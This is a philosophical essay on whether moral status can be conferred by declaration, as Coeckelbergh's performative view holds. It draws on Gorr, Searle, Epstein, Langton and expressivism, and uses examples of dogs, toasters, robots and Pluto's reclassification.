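Steps 1 to 4 do not support step 5. It is easy to think they do, because Gorr's condition that "only linguistic performances" are required can mean either that nothing else is needed or that nothing else would be enough. The strong version of Coeckelbergh's view includes something like step 5, since it holds that moral status is nothing beyond what people create through speech and other performances. But he needs a separate argument for it, because it does not follow from the claim that declarations are enough.

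If a boy sets fire to a stray dog for fun in a country where nobody has ever declared anything about dogs, step 5 implies that he does not wrong the dog. If step 5 is false, he may well wrong it, and the only surprising part of the performative view is that a declaration could give a toaster the same protection. People who are horrified by the view are usually thinking of cases like the dog, but steps 1 to 4 support only the conclusion about the toaster.

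It also does not follow that moral status can vary without any difference in the facts. Philosophers say that one kind of feature supervenes on another if things can't differ in the first without differing in the second. For example, a painting's composition supervenes on where the paint is, because nobody can change the composition without changing where some of the paint is. Nearly all ethicists accept that moral features supervene on the other facts, which means that two acts can't differ only in whether they are wrong.

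The town made a declaration about only one of the two toasters, so their difference in status is not a counterexample to supervenience. A declaration is an event like any other. On the performative view, a thing's moral status does not supervene on its intrinsic properties alone, but it can still supervene on those properties together with what people have said and done. A counterexample would need two towns that were alike in everything, including their declarations, but whose toasters differed in status, which Coeckelbergh's view does not allow.

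Supervenience requires only that there be some difference between two toasters if their moral status differs, not that the difference be a good reason to treat one better. A line in the minutes may be a silly reason to do so, but that is a moral objection to giving declarations so much weight.

### Naming one thing and adopting a rule

The town has so far picked out one toaster, but communities can also adopt general rules. The human rights declarations that Coeckelbergh relies on don't name individuals. Searle thinks that human rights are status functions, but unusual ones, because people have them just by being human. Most other rights depend on a person's place in an institution, as a wife's rights depend on her marriage. So even on Searle's account, we have to find out whether a creature is human to know whether it has human rights.

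Now suppose the town declares that whatever is sentient has moral status. A dog there has moral status because it is sentient, without a separate declaration. The townspeople can also be wrong about which things have moral status. If biologists show next year that lobsters are sentient, lobsters will have had moral status since the town adopted the rule, and cooks who boiled them alive in the meantime will have broken the rule unknowingly.

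Tsohatzidis's objection that rules alone do not create the facts they provide for applies here too, since a rule granting moral status to sentient beings would give it to nothing in a world without any. But rules differ in what else has to happen. Under a rule about when a judge may sentence someone to death, which is another of his examples, a judge has to speak. Under a law that makes people adults at eighteen, they become adults on their birthday without anyone saying anything. A rule about sentience is like the law on adulthood, because once the town has adopted it, the dog only needs to be sentient to have moral status.

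Gorr herself thinks of declarations of moral status as general. Following the philosopher Mary Anne Warren, she assumes that people ascribe moral status to types of entity, so that someone who declares "robots have moral status" gives it to all robots, or to all robots of some type. But this is a rule whose condition is being a robot, and it does nothing for a dog or a lump of gravel. Even on Gorr's reading, then, an entity's properties settle whether the declaration covers it. What is independent of those properties is which condition the community picks. It could choose being a robot, being sentient or being green. (Whether it would have any good reason to choose sentience is a separate question.)

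The exact condition a declaration sets for moral status matters a good deal. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply to Sætra that properties still matter in the relational approach, but as they appear to the people who deal with the entity. A town could adopt this view by declaring that anything that seems sentient to people has moral status. For most dogs, this rule would give the same result as one based on sentience itself.

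If moral status depends on whether a being seems sentient to people, a newborn's actual sentience might not matter. Into the 1980s, some surgeons operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they believed that newborns hardly felt pain. If moral status depends on sentience itself, they were mistreating babies who had that status, whatever they believed. But if it depends on appearances, the surgeons would have done the babies no wrong had nobody seen them as sentient.

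Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would say, following Kant, that people only have access to how things appear to them. Researchers later measured stress hormones in newborns during surgery, and one can call those measurements appearances too. But the measurements led surgeons to think they had been wrong before, and the surgeons could not have been wrong if there was nothing to be right about except the earlier appearances.

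The reply to Sætra also does not answer Sven Nyholm, another critic whom Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote. Nyholm grants that people usually don't identify a creature's properties first and then work out how to treat it, but he maintains that its mental properties still help determine which treatment is appropriate. A surgeon may never have asked whether a baby can feel pain, but the baby's pain can still be the reason an anaesthetic is appropriate.

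### Grounds, anchors and Pluto

If a town adopts a rule that sentient beings have moral status, its decision puts the rule in place, and a dog's sentience gives the dog status under that rule. In *The Ant Trap*, Brian Epstein (2015) calls the fact that gives a particular thing its status a ground, and whatever puts the rule in place an anchor. *Brian Epstein's radical metaphysics* (2017) illustrates grounding with a mob running down Howe Street. Bob and Jane are in the mob, and their running down the street is part of what makes it true that the mob did.

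The International Astronomical Union's vote on what a planet is, in August 2006, is a good example of anchoring. Members decided that a planet in the solar system must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto shares its part of the solar system with many other icy bodies, so it fails the last condition, and astronomers now class it as a dwarf planet.

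Astronomers' 2006 vote in Prague is the anchor: it explains why a planet has to clear its neighbourhood. Neptune's orbit, shape and cleared neighbourhood are the grounds of its being a planet, so a teacher who is asked why Neptune is a planet should cite those properties rather than the vote.

Only Pluto's classification changed that August. An earlier draft of the definition would have counted as a planet any nearly round body that orbits a star and is neither a star nor a moon. Under that draft, Ceres, the largest asteroid, would have become a planet partly because of its roundness, even though its shape would not have changed.

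The following year, the New Mexico House of Representatives resolved that Pluto be declared a planet as it passes through the state's night skies. The resolution set no condition that Pluto or any other body had to meet, so no measurement could have shown that Pluto didn't qualify. Here, as with the town's toaster, the declaration itself is the ground, the fact that gives a single thing its status. The anchor is whatever gives the declaration that effect, if anything does.

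Many people would say the astronomers in Prague changed only what the word "planet" covers. If the town likewise changed only what the phrase "moral status" covers, it gave no one a new reason to be kind to dogs. The Prague vote illustrates how a decision and a property can each contribute to a thing's status, but it is not evidence that morality depends on any decision.

An anchor doesn't have to be a declaration, either. In *Replies to Hawley, Mikkola and Hindriks*, Epstein says that collective acceptance is not an adequate account of anchoring and that his book has examples of anchoring without it. A rule about sentience might take hold through upbringing and habit without anyone announcing it. Coeckelbergh expressed a similar idea before he proposed the performative view, writing that membership of the moral community "has to grow". Someone could therefore hold that people anchor every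 moral rule but deny that they do so by declaration.

Some philosophers think Epstein should drop the distinction. Hawley (2017), in *Comments on Brian Epstein's The Ant Trap*, recommends this and says his project does not need it. Guala (2016), in *Epstein on Anchors and Grounds*, complains that it is ambiguous between tokens, such as one particular dog, and types, such as dogs in general. "Why does this dog count?" is about one animal, and under the town's rule the answer is that it is sentient. But "Why do dogs count?" could mean either what dogs have in common or why the town has a rule that covers them. Epstein, in *Replies to Guala and Gallotti*, responds partly by separating different questions people might ask about grounds and about anchors. That seems enough to handle the dog example, as long as whoever asks makes clear which question she means.

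### A dog and a toaster

Suppose the council has declared that the toaster in the town hall has moral status, but nobody has made a declaration about the dog outside. The dog is sentient and the toaster is not. Whether each has moral status depends on which theory is true.

| Theory | Does the dog count? | Does the toaster count? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual declaration only: a thing counts only if a community has declared that this very thing counts | No | Yes | The council named the toaster and not the dog |
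| Declared rule: a thing counts only under a rule the town has adopted, and its rule is that whatever is sentient counts | Yes | No | The dog meets the condition in the rule |
| Property view: a thing counts if and only if it is sentient | Yes | No | The dog is sentient |
| Either suffices: a thing counts if it is sentient or if a community has declared that it counts | Yes | Yes | The dog is sentient, and the council named the toaster |

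The dog's sentience is irrelevant only if individual declarations are the sole source of moral status. Someone who accepts steps 1 to 4 but rejects step 5 can hold that either sentience or a declaration is enough. She must then accept that the toaster has moral status, but she doesn't have to deny that the dog does.

The declared rule and the property view imply the same answers about the dog and the toaster. They would also imply the same answer about every other creature in the town, including lobsters, once biologists had settled whether lobsters are sentient. A visitor who recorded which things the townspeople treated as mattering, and how they argued about doubtful cases, could not tell from her notes which theory was true.

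The two views differ about a case in which the town never adopted its rule. On the property view, the dog would still have counted because it would still have been sentient. On the declared rule theory, it would not have counted, because no rule would have made its sentience matter. That theory implies that someone who kicked the dog for fun would not have wronged it, even though the kick would have hurt just as much.

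A defender of the declared rule can reply by returning to the example of the planets. Neptune was a planet in the age of the dinosaurs, although nobody had voted on a definition. It is natural to say this because people apply today's definition to a time when there was none. Similarly, when the townspeople imagine the town without their rule, they can still judge the dog by the rule they actually have and conclude that the dog would have counted.

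Philosophers call this exportation, because it carries a rule into a situation where nobody has put it in place. It is central to a dispute between Epstein and Jonathan Schaffer. As Epstein explains in his reply, Schaffer holds that anchoring is just one kind of grounding. If so, the vote is among the facts that give the dog its status, and without the vote the dog would not have had it. If Epstein is right to keep anchors and grounds apart, the dog's sentience can be the whole ground, and the townspeople can apply their rule to a town that never adopted it. (Whether they can also apply it to neighbours who reject it is a harder question.)

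Exportation makes the declared rule look much more like the property view, because it lets the townspeople say, as a defender of the property view would, that the dog would have counted whatever the council had done. But suppose the council had adopted the rule that whatever is green counts. The townspeople, judging by their actual rule, say that the dog would still have counted. The people in the imagined town, judging by the green rule, say that the dog doesn't count and the hedge does. If votes are all that anchors such rules, the people in the imagined town have applied their own rule correctly, and there is nothing else they could have got wrong. On the property view, they are wrong about the dog, and would be even if every town on Earth had voted the same way.

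## Who could have the authority to declare moral status?

A town council can vote on who has moral status, but the vote decides the matter only if the council has the authority to decide it. Gorr illustrates this with the 2020 American presidential election. Donald Trump could say the same words as Congress, but he lacked its authority to declare who had won.

Searle explained the difference in *How performatives work* (1989). In his view the words have no special meaning that gives them this power. People have conventions, rules and institutions that let certain utterances create the facts they describe. He gave four conditions for a declaration to succeed:

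1. There is an institution over and above language itself.
2. The speaker, and sometimes the hearer, holds a special position in it.
3. There is a convention that certain sentences count as declarations within that institution.
4. The speaker intends her words to create the fact they describe.

A registrar at a wedding meets all four conditions. There is a law of marriage, she holds an office under it, the law treats her saying "I now pronounce you married" as the act that marries the couple, and she intends it to marry them. If she says the sentence at a rehearsal, she does not marry the couple, because she does not intend to.

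### Looking for the registrar

Gorr leaves open whether there is an institution of morality at all. She mentions that Beauchamp and Childress, in their medical ethics textbook, call common morality a social institution that includes principles, rules, rights and virtues. Morality probably is an institution in that loose sense, but people can share a set of standards without giving anyone the authority to declare that robots have moral status. Etiquette is an institution in the same sense, and nobody can make a gesture rude by announcing that it is.

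Gorr doubts that anyone has the authority that the second condition requires. If my neighbour tells me that toasters have moral status, I have no reason to treat mine differently, because he has no authority to impose moral obligations on me. Some religions and the law have such authorities, but ordinary morality does not.

Perhaps everyone has the authority to declare moral status. Gorr concludes that their declarations could never create a fact, since some people would declare that robots matter and others that they don't, but disagreement alone doesn't rule this out. The members of a chess club may disagree about when to close and still fix a closing time, because they all accept that a majority vote decides it. A member who loses the vote may dislike the result, but he can't think that the club still closes at the old time. People could jointly confer moral status in the same way, but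 only if they accepted that a vote decides who matters. I see no sign that they do, since someone who loses a vote about whether fish matter may go along with the result and still think the majority is mistaken.

Gorr then argues that the third condition fails because people who argue about morality expect reasons. She cites DeGrazia's remark that it is mere dogma to claim moral status for something without being able to say why. A registrar, by contrast, doesn't have to persuade the guests that the couple are married. But many declarations do call for reasons. A head teacher normally has to give reasons for expelling a pupil, but even if they are bad, the pupil has to stay away until somebody overturns the decision. If I say that robots have moral status and my reasons are bad, my saying so doesn't create even a temporary obligation to them. So I think Gorr is right that there is no such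 convention, though the demand for reasons is not quite enough to show it.

The fourth condition is that the speaker must intend to make a declaration. Most people who say that robots have moral status are trying to convince others of something they believe is already true. Coeckelbergh himself notes that robot ethicists such as Bryson deny that they help to create the moral status they talk about. If they are sincere, then on Searle's account they are right, because they don't intend to declare anything.

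### What Peter Singer did

Coeckelbergh and Gorr disagree most directly about *Animal Liberation* (1975), in which the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued that animals matter morally because they can suffer. Coeckelbergh grants that Singer presented this as a truth about animals, but he thinks the book also changed the situation of some animals, so Singer's words were "politically performative".

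Gorr agrees that the book changed minds but denies that Singer was declaring anything. The book made Singer prominent but didn't give him the power to settle the question. Raymond Frey argued in 1979 that animals have no moral status, and he was as well placed to declare this as Singer was to declare the opposite. Singer also won people over with an argument, and hardly anyone would have changed their mind if the book had only repeated the sentence "animals have moral status". A registrar's declaration, by contrast, takes effect however badly she argues. And if Singer was trying to convince his readers, he lacked the intention a declaration requires.

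Gorr also doubts that the moral status of animals has ever become a social fact like the value of a twenty-dollar note. She quotes Simon Coghlan's verdict that Singer's book "changed the world but not enough", and points out that people are eating more meat and that most of the animals raised for it still live in cruel conditions. I find this less convincing, because people often accept a rule and break it, as drivers do with speed limits. But her doubt is still a problem for anyone who says both that acceptance creates moral status and that Singer's book created it, because it is hard to say how far people have accepted that animals matter.

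Gorr tests Coeckelbergh's view against Searle's conditions, and she acknowledges that others might interpret it through Austin or Butler instead. A follower of Butler would probably drop the fourth condition, since people who walk and dress in gendered ways seldom mean to create gender. On that reading, Singer's readers may have helped to create the moral status of calves by refusing to eat veal, whether or not they meant to. That may be a better account of what happened after 1975, but it doesn't involve anyone declaring moral status.

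### A proposal and its acceptance

Searle's conditions apply where people already have conventions to rely on. Kirk Ludwig (2017) described declarations that rely on none. Suppose some children are inventing a game and one of them says the oak tree is home. No rule gives her the right to decide this, and the tree becomes home only if the others play along. Ludwig says such a speaker offers her declaration provisionally. Coeckelbergh probably has something similar in mind when he writes that "we" create the status of robots through what we say as users and as people with a stake in how companies and governments develop them.

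Gorr builds a dilemma from these two cases. Suppose someone declares that robots have moral status. If she relies on existing conventions, she fails, because they give nobody the power to confer it. If she relies on none, she has only made a proposal. Whether robots get the status then depends on whether people accept that they have it, which could happen without any declaration. People might discover that robots have a capacity nobody knew about, or just get used to treating them kindly.

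Other philosophers had already made this complaint about Searle's account of institutions in general. In *Whatever You Say* (The New Republic), Simon Blackburn recalls Hume's example of two men who row a boat without having promised each other anything. Each man rows because both benefit if both row, and neither benefits if only one does. Blackburn writes that conventions can be "slow growths" of this kind and that "Declaration is unnecessary". Colin McGinn argued in The New York Review of Books that if everyone regarded certain things as money and used them that way, they would be money even if nobody could speak. But a mindless machine that produced the sounds "This is money" would not turn anything into money.

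Searle can reply that he never required anyone to pronounce a sentence, only a representation with the same logical structure as a declaration. In one of his examples, he gives beers to three people in a pub and says that just pushing each glass towards its new owner can be a speech act. McGinn objects that sitting down on a chair in the pub would then be a speech act too, since it gives the sitter a temporary right to the chair. Hindriks (2013), in *Restructuring Searle’s Making the Social World*, complains that Searle's notion confuses more than it enlightens. Hindriks thinks that Searle's claim is trivially true if he means only that people's beliefs about institutions involve language. Gorr makes the same complaint about Coeckelbergh.

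The charge of triviality goes a little too far. The claim that moral status depends on acceptance, as money does and a toothache doesn't, is substantial and possibly false, but it no longer gives words any role. Gorr's dilemma does not refute it. A defender of the strong version could give up declarations and say that acceptance conferred moral status all along. Hindriks objects to that too, on the grounds that people have human rights even where nobody recognises them. Most people who talk about human rights would agree with him, but his objection won't persuade someone who thinks that rights consist in recognition.

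### Getting authority by taking it

Gorr looks for a speaker who already has authority, but people sometimes acquire authority by speaking. The philosopher Richmond Thomason describes a group who can't decide where to eat. One of them asks for suggestions, picks a restaurant and tells somebody to get two cabs while she books a table. Nobody objects, so she becomes the leader by acting as if she already were.

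Rae Langton's *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act* (2015) explains such cases with David Lewis's idea of accommodation, in which listeners supply whatever a speaker's remark needs in order to be acceptable. Somebody who says "even George could win" takes for granted that George is not a leading candidate, and unless a listener protests, everyone carries on as if that were settled. Austin had imagined one castaway on a desert island ordering another to pick up wood, and thought the speaker had no genuine authority to do so. Langton replies that this depends on the other castaway. If the second castaway goes along with the order, the first gains the authority he took for granted, and the second therefore has an obligation to pick up wood.

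Ishani Maitra used a similar idea in 2012 to explain hate speech. In her example, a man on a subway shouts racist abuse at an Arab woman while the other passengers stay silent. A legislature in a racist state has the authority to rank some people below others, but it is puzzling how an ordinary passenger could have it. Maitra argues that the other passengers can give it to him by not objecting. *Reverse hate speech pragmatics and the authority problem* proposes instead that speakers can already have informal social authority.

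A speaker may not need an official position to declare moral status. Suppose a new carer in a home that uses Paro, the robot seal, tells her colleagues, "We don't throw him in the cupboard. He matters too." She has no authority over them, but nobody objects, and within a month the staff are telling off anyone who handles the seal roughly. Her words and their failure to object have created a new duty.

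Langton says the speakers in her examples create local duties, which hold within a practice and have no more standing than the practice deserves. Under the rules of slavery, a slave whose master tells him to fetch wood has a duty to fetch it. Such a duty, Langton writes, "can bind someone, even though they should not", and she allows that more fundamental norms may condemn the whole practice. The carers' duty to be gentle with Paro could be like their duty to wear a uniform. A visitor could learn about it and still not know whether a carer would wrong the seal by throwing it in the cupboard.

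The difference between social rank and moral status is clearest in the subway case. The man may well lower the woman's rank in that carriage. But if the passengers' silence also let him lower her moral status, he would wrong her less the more he succeeded. In fact, he wrongs her more by succeeding, which makes sense only if she still matters as much as she did when she boarded. A defender of the strong version could answer that a carriage of strangers is too small a community to determine anyone's moral status. If so, a speaker doesn't gain authority over moral status just because bystanders fail to object.

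Silence is also poor evidence of acceptance. In *The Contract of Language*, Leezenberg (2011) objects that Searle treats tolerating something as agreeing to it. On Searle's analysis of "you're fired", the employer and the employee both accept that the job is over, but the employee may only feel unable to contest it. Searle later added that acceptance need not involve approval, since many people in Nazi Germany went along with the regime out of prudence or apathy.

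For some statuses, it hardly matters why people accept them. No institution allowed a group of the king's subjects to declare American independence in 1776, and Searle says the men who did so acted as if one existed. Britain recognised the new country unwillingly in 1783, after losing a war, but the country was no less independent for that. If unwilling acceptance could also settle moral status, anyone who could frighten the other passengers into silence could decide who matters.

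Langton (2026), in *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech*, suggests that listeners can answer harmful speech by contradicting it or by undermining the power that makes it harmful. A passenger might tell the man that what he says is false, or ask who put him in charge. That question would also be a good answer to the castaway who wants wood. It would be strange to ask it of someone who had just said that cats matter because they can suffer, since she doesn't need to be in charge of anything to be right about that.

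She might, however, have the authority that comes from knowing a subject. Langton, following Joseph Raz, says that a doctor's order to stop smoking gets its force from the doctor's expertise. Some of Singer's readers may have deferred to him in a similar way. But the doctor's order does not make smoking bad for the lungs. Langton also thinks a quack can gain credibility from his patients' trust, but not knowledge. If there are experts on moral status, they too must know about something that their words did not create.

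### Worth that God bestows

Perhaps such authority would have to come from outside humanity. In his 1975 taxonomy, Searle exempted God from the rule that declarations need an institution to work, giving "Let there be light" as an example. A believer might think that God could confer moral status in the same way. The American philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff has defended a similar view, but on his account God confers worth by loving people, not by speaking.

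Wolterstorff thinks of rights as legitimate claims to treatment that befits one's worth, so he needs to explain where human worth comes from. He rules out capacities such as reasoning because people do not have them equally. He instead grounds human worth in the "relational property of being loved by God", a phrase quoted in First Things' *Righting Wrongs and Wronging Rights*. The Immanent Frame's *Not a foundation but a raft* (2009) explains his view that God loves all human beings equally and so confers worth on all of them. The reviewer in First Things compares this to *The Velveteen Rabbit*, a children's story in which a boy's love makes his toy rabbit real.

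Wolterstorff calls his argument "hypothetical" in a passage that *Wolterstorff on Rights Grounded in Respect of Worth 3.2.7* (2009) quotes. He means it to show that someone who already believes God loves everyone like this has a foundation for human rights, and he does not claim to have proved that God does.

The comparison with the toy rabbit raises a difficulty for Wolterstorff. If I tear up a toy that a boy loves, I wrong the boy and not the toy, which has at most derived moral status. By the same reasoning, a murderer would wrong God, who loves the victim, and not the victim. Wolterstorff can answer that God's love gives the victim worth of her own, which the murderer fails to respect. But outside the story, a boy's love does not give a toy worth of its own, so Wolterstorff needs to explain why God's love gives people such worth.

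### Euthyphro's question

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. *What Euthyphro Couldn't Have Said* questions a modern version of this problem, aimed at the view that God's will makes acts right. The problem is that either an act is right because God wills it, which makes morality arbitrary, or God wills it because it is right, in which case God's will is not what makes it right.

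Wessling (2014), in *A dilemma for Wolterstorff’s theistic grounding of human dignity and rights*, raises a similar problem about human worth by asking whether God must love every human being in the way that bestows dignity. If God must, then something about human beings ensures that love, and that feature is plausibly the real source of their dignity. Wessling also sees a problem if God need not love everyone in this way. God could then love only one of two people who were exactly alike in body and mind, and the other would have no worth.

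Suppose a town council declares that dogs have moral status and doorknobs don't. If its reason is that dogs can suffer, then their suffering seems to be why they matter, and the vote seems to add nothing. If it has no reason, its choice of dogs over doorknobs is arbitrary.

But the reason for conferring a status may not be what gives someone or something that status. McGinn points out that money has to be fairly stable, so people have a good reason to make coins of metal and not of ice. But a coin isn't money because it lasts, since a horseshoe lasts just as well. Adoption is a closer comparison. A couple adopt a boy because he needs a home. His need doesn't make him their son, since the girl in the next bed needs a home just as much. The adoption makes him their son and gives them duties to him that they don't have to her, even if they had no reason to choose him over her.

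I think this reply works for money and for adoption, but it has trouble with moral status, which takes only some moral reason, however slight, to treat a thing well for its own sake. Suppose the council decides to protect dogs for the dogs' sake, because it hurts them when people kick them. If that is a moral reason, then people already had a moral reason not to kick dogs, for the dogs' own sake. So dogs had moral status before anyone voted. The couple's reason for adopting the boy did not imply that he was already their son. (The vote might still turn a slight reason into a strict duty, but that would not be conferring moral status on something that had none.)

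Wolterstorff may be able to avoid this problem, because love doesn't need that kind of reason. Parents love their daughter without first judging her more deserving than other children, and nobody accuses them of being arbitrary. God might love human beings in the same way. But the parents' love gives them a special reason to treat her well, while a stranger should not hurt her even if nobody loves her. Wolterstorff can reply that God loves everyone, so no girl is unloved. But he still has to explain why God's love, unlike the parents', gives every stranger a reason to treat her well for her own sake.

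The council might also act for the sake of human beings, either to please dog owners or because it fears, as Kant did, that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people. These reasons do not presuppose that dogs already matter for their own sake, and they do not prevent the council from creating a duty to the dogs themselves. A man who promises to mow his neighbour's lawn only to impress his boss still owes it to the neighbour, not to the boss. But others could already owe the neighbour things, and the promise only gave her one more claim. If dogs did not matter before the vote, the council would have to make them beings to whom people can owe anything at all, and the promise example does not show how it could.

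## Do claims about moral status report facts or make them?

People who say that robots have moral status are usually arguing with someone who disagrees, not casting a vote or exercising the powers of an office. Gorr thinks such arguments would be impossible on the performative view. She imagines Don, whose community treats robots kindly and frowns on anyone who doesn't, and Susan, whose community thinks of robots as mere machines. On the performative view, robots have moral status in Don's community but not in Susan's.

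Gorr asks what Don could say to persuade Susan to be kind to robots. Don can tell her that his community has declared that robots matter, but hers hasn't. A declaration needs no justification, so he has none to offer her. Gorr compares them to a mother who declares that her newborn's name is Mary and a father who declares that it is Jane. These parents are finding out which of them has the power to name the baby rather than having a real debate.

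But parents do debate what to name a baby. The mother may say that Mary was her grandmother's name, and the father that the family already has two Marys. These are reasons for or against giving the baby the name, not evidence about whether she already has it. Don could likewise tell Susan that people in his community have grown gentler with one another since they started being kind to robots, and that her community should try it. So Gorr goes too far when she says that neither could explain to the other why their community made its declaration.

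Don still can't give his most natural reason, that rough treatment is bad for the robots themselves. If that is already a moral reason, robots mattered before anyone declared it, just as dogs did before the town council voted. And when Susan replies that robots are only machines, she seems to be telling Don that he is mistaken. On the performative view, neither of them is mistaken, and they contradict each other no more than a driver in Leeds who says that people must keep left contradicts a driver in Lyon who says that they must keep right.

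Blackburn's review of Searle in The New Republic helps to explain why Susan is unmoved. Blackburn grants that if it is someone's job to pick up the rubbish, others can criticise him for not doing it, whether or not he wants to. But he denies that "because it's your job" will move a person who doesn't care about the job. Don's neighbours can likewise criticise him for kicking a robot, but Susan doesn't even have the equivalent of the job.

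### Asserting instead of declaring

Gorr proposes that someone who says "robots have moral status" is normally making an assertion. Anyone can assert something without holding a special position, just as anyone can join a moral argument. People in these arguments also offer reasons and try to convince others of what they believe, as Searle thinks people do when they assert. Gorr adds that people widely believe claims about moral status describe something true.

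This last reason is weak against Coeckelbergh, who agrees that people usually believe this but questions whether they are right. It is also unclear how firmly people hold the belief. Sodoma (2021), in *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, discusses experiments in which Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues described serious wrongs to students and told them that a classmate thought the act was wrong but somebody else disagreed. The students then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that at least one of the two must be mistaken.

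The students agreed more when the dissenter was another classmate. The average was 4.4 when he belonged to an invented tribe of warriors, and 3.2 when he was an extraterrestrial whose main goal was to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. Sodoma suggests that the students think such disagreements can involve a mistake but need not. They may also have had no clear opinion. The scores don't show a firm belief that moral claims describe the same facts for everyone, though none of the questions was about moral status.

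Gorr's proposal also leaves open what makes the assertion true. Don could be reporting that robots have the status his community gave them, much as a tourist reports that a piece of paper is a twenty-euro note. Susan still couldn't contradict him then by describing her own community. They disagree only if they are talking about the same fact, and calling their claims assertions doesn't guarantee that. Gorr has good grounds for thinking that Don isn't declaring anything, but they don't establish whether the fact he reports depends on somebody's acceptance.

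Coeckelbergh can be right that people use claims about moral status to change how others behave, and Gorr can be right that these claims are assertions, because an assertion can change what people do without making itself true. For example, a shout that a bridge is down can stop people from crossing even if the bridge is intact. An umpire's call both reports where the ball landed and settles the point, but that is because the players have agreed to abide by it.

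### Arguing about a word

Susan and Don might disagree without stating incompatible facts. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell 2013) describes metalinguistic negotiation, in which people use a word in competing ways and thereby argue, often without noticing, about how everyone should use it. In one example, Oscar and Callie have both tasted the chili they are cooking. He says it is spicy and she says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes and are negotiating how hot food has to be to count as spicy. This matters because cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone calls a dish spicy.

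The word "torture" is a more serious example. The United Nations defines torture as severe physical or mental suffering inflicted to get information or to punish. The US Justice Department once counted pain as torture only if it reached the level of death, organ failure or lasting damage to a significant body function. A speaker using the first definition can truly say that waterboarding is torture, and a speaker using the second can truly say that it isn't. They still disagree, because each is recommending a definition for deciding what interrogators may do.

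Plunkett and Sundell think that two people disagree when they accept things that nobody could rationally accept together. What they accept need not be what their sentences literally mean. Suppose one student says that a helium nucleus contains one proton and another says that it contains two. On a familiar theory of number words, "one" literally means "at least one", so both sentences are true. The students still disagree, because the first has communicated that the nucleus contains exactly one.

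If this is right, Don may mean by "moral status" the standing his community gives, while Susan means the standing hers gives. Each says something true about robots. But Don is also recommending that people use the phrase to cover robots, and Susan is recommending that they don't. So their disagreement doesn't show that one is asserting what the other denies. Plunkett and Sundell, in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, repeat that inferring shared meaning from genuine disagreement requires substantial further argument. They don't claim that every moral dispute is a negotiation over words, but Gorr has to give a reason to think that this one isn't.

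Negotiation also avoids the problem with Searle's fourth condition, because people can negotiate over a word without intending to. Most people who argue about robots would probably deny they are arguing about a word, but ordinary speakers are often wrong about how their language works.

This lets defenders of the performative view explain how Don and Susan really disagree, but it means that Don's claim is no longer a declaration. He is recommending a usage, which Susan can reject. If she accepts it, and everyone starts applying the phrase "moral status" to robots, then robots have a new label, as Pluto did. Someone who holds the strong version will say that moral status is just having the label and the practices that go with it, but Susan can still ask why she should use the label for robots.

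Sodoma uses metalinguistic negotiation to defend a form of moral relativism. Her example is a dispute over eating animals between people from two communities with different moral norms, and she wants to explain why such a dispute gives each side some reason to reconsider its view. Friends splitting a restaurant bill have such a reason if one calculates that each person owes $43 and another calculates $45, but people who disagree about whether licorice is tasty do not.

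Sodoma's explanation is that moral words have the function of helping people decide how to treat others and what to hold one another responsible for. One community's standards may serve this function better than another's, so a person can say something true by her own community's standards and still be at fault for using them. If two sets of standards serve it equally well, neither side is at fault.

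Susan and Don now have something to argue about, but a community can't make its standards serve their function well just by declaring that they do. If people use "moral status" to pick out what they should protect for its own sake, they will find it hard to avoid arguing about whether things can go well or badly for a robot. A defender of the property view could take part in this negotiation and win it.

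The dispute also may not be about words at all. Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that negotiation over words is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Suppose Susan and Don agree to drop the phrase "moral status" and say only "protected in Don's town" and "protected in Susan's town". Susan then starts to break up an old robot for parts, and Don stands in her way. They disagree as much as before, though they have no phrase left to negotiate over.

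Plunkett and Sundell can reply that people often argue about a word because they disagree about something else. A couple may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to decide which car to buy. Plunkett and Sundell also think two people can disagree about which concept should guide their lives before they have met or learned each other's language. This seems right, but then the important disagreement is about how to treat the robot, and the argument over the phrase is only one place where it comes up.

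### A clash of attitudes

Expressivists start from the disagreement about how to treat the robot. They hold that someone who makes a moral claim is mainly expressing an attitude, such as approval or a plan for how to act, rather than describing anything. Don favours protecting robots and Susan opposes it. On Plunkett and Sundell's account, this can count as a genuine disagreement. In their example, a man who once wanted to be an astronaut and now wants to be a philosopher disagrees, in a sense, with his younger self, although neither need be mistaken about any fact.

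Expressivists agree with Coeckelbergh that people who say "robots have moral status" are doing something other than reporting. But expressing an attitude is not the same as making a declaration. A crowd that boos a referee's decision expresses disapproval without changing the decision. Expressivism therefore supports the claim that moral talk isn't mainly descriptive, but not the claim that such talk creates moral status.

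Sodoma objects to one way of combining expressivism with relativism. If no standard applies to attitudes, it is hard to see why Susan should reconsider hers just because Don's is different. An expressivist can reply that people have attitudes towards their own attitudes. Susan may not want to be callous, or may suspect that she thinks of robots as she does because her employer sells them. Don can appeal to such attitudes. If he could show her that a robot feels pain, her existing attitude to pain might be enough to change her mind about breaking it up. He would be giving her a reason in the ordinary sense, without having to mention what anyone has declared.

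### Caring about dogs without moral realism

Coeckelbergh mainly contrasts his performative view with moral realism, which he describes as the position that moral sentences refer to objective features of the world that don't depend on human subjects. But rejecting moral realism doesn't commit someone to the performative view or anything close to it. A person who doubts that such features exist can still think that a dog matters because it can suffer.

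Blackburn is an expressivist who calls his position quasi-realism, because he thinks expressivists can earn the right to say most of what realists say. In 1981 he considered someone who says that kicking dogs would have been all right if people had felt differently about it. Blackburn treats this remark as expressing an attitude that makes the decision to kick dogs depend on human feelings. Decent people don't have that attitude. They object to kicking dogs because it hurts the dog, and it would hurt the dog however anybody felt.

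An expressivist can also reject the claim that kicking dogs would have been all right if no community had declared otherwise. On this view, dogs would have mattered anyway because they would still have felt pain. A realist may object that the expressivist has only expressed another attitude. Blackburn would admit this, but he could reply that the attitude is about the dog's pain, not about any declaration.

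### When the response decides

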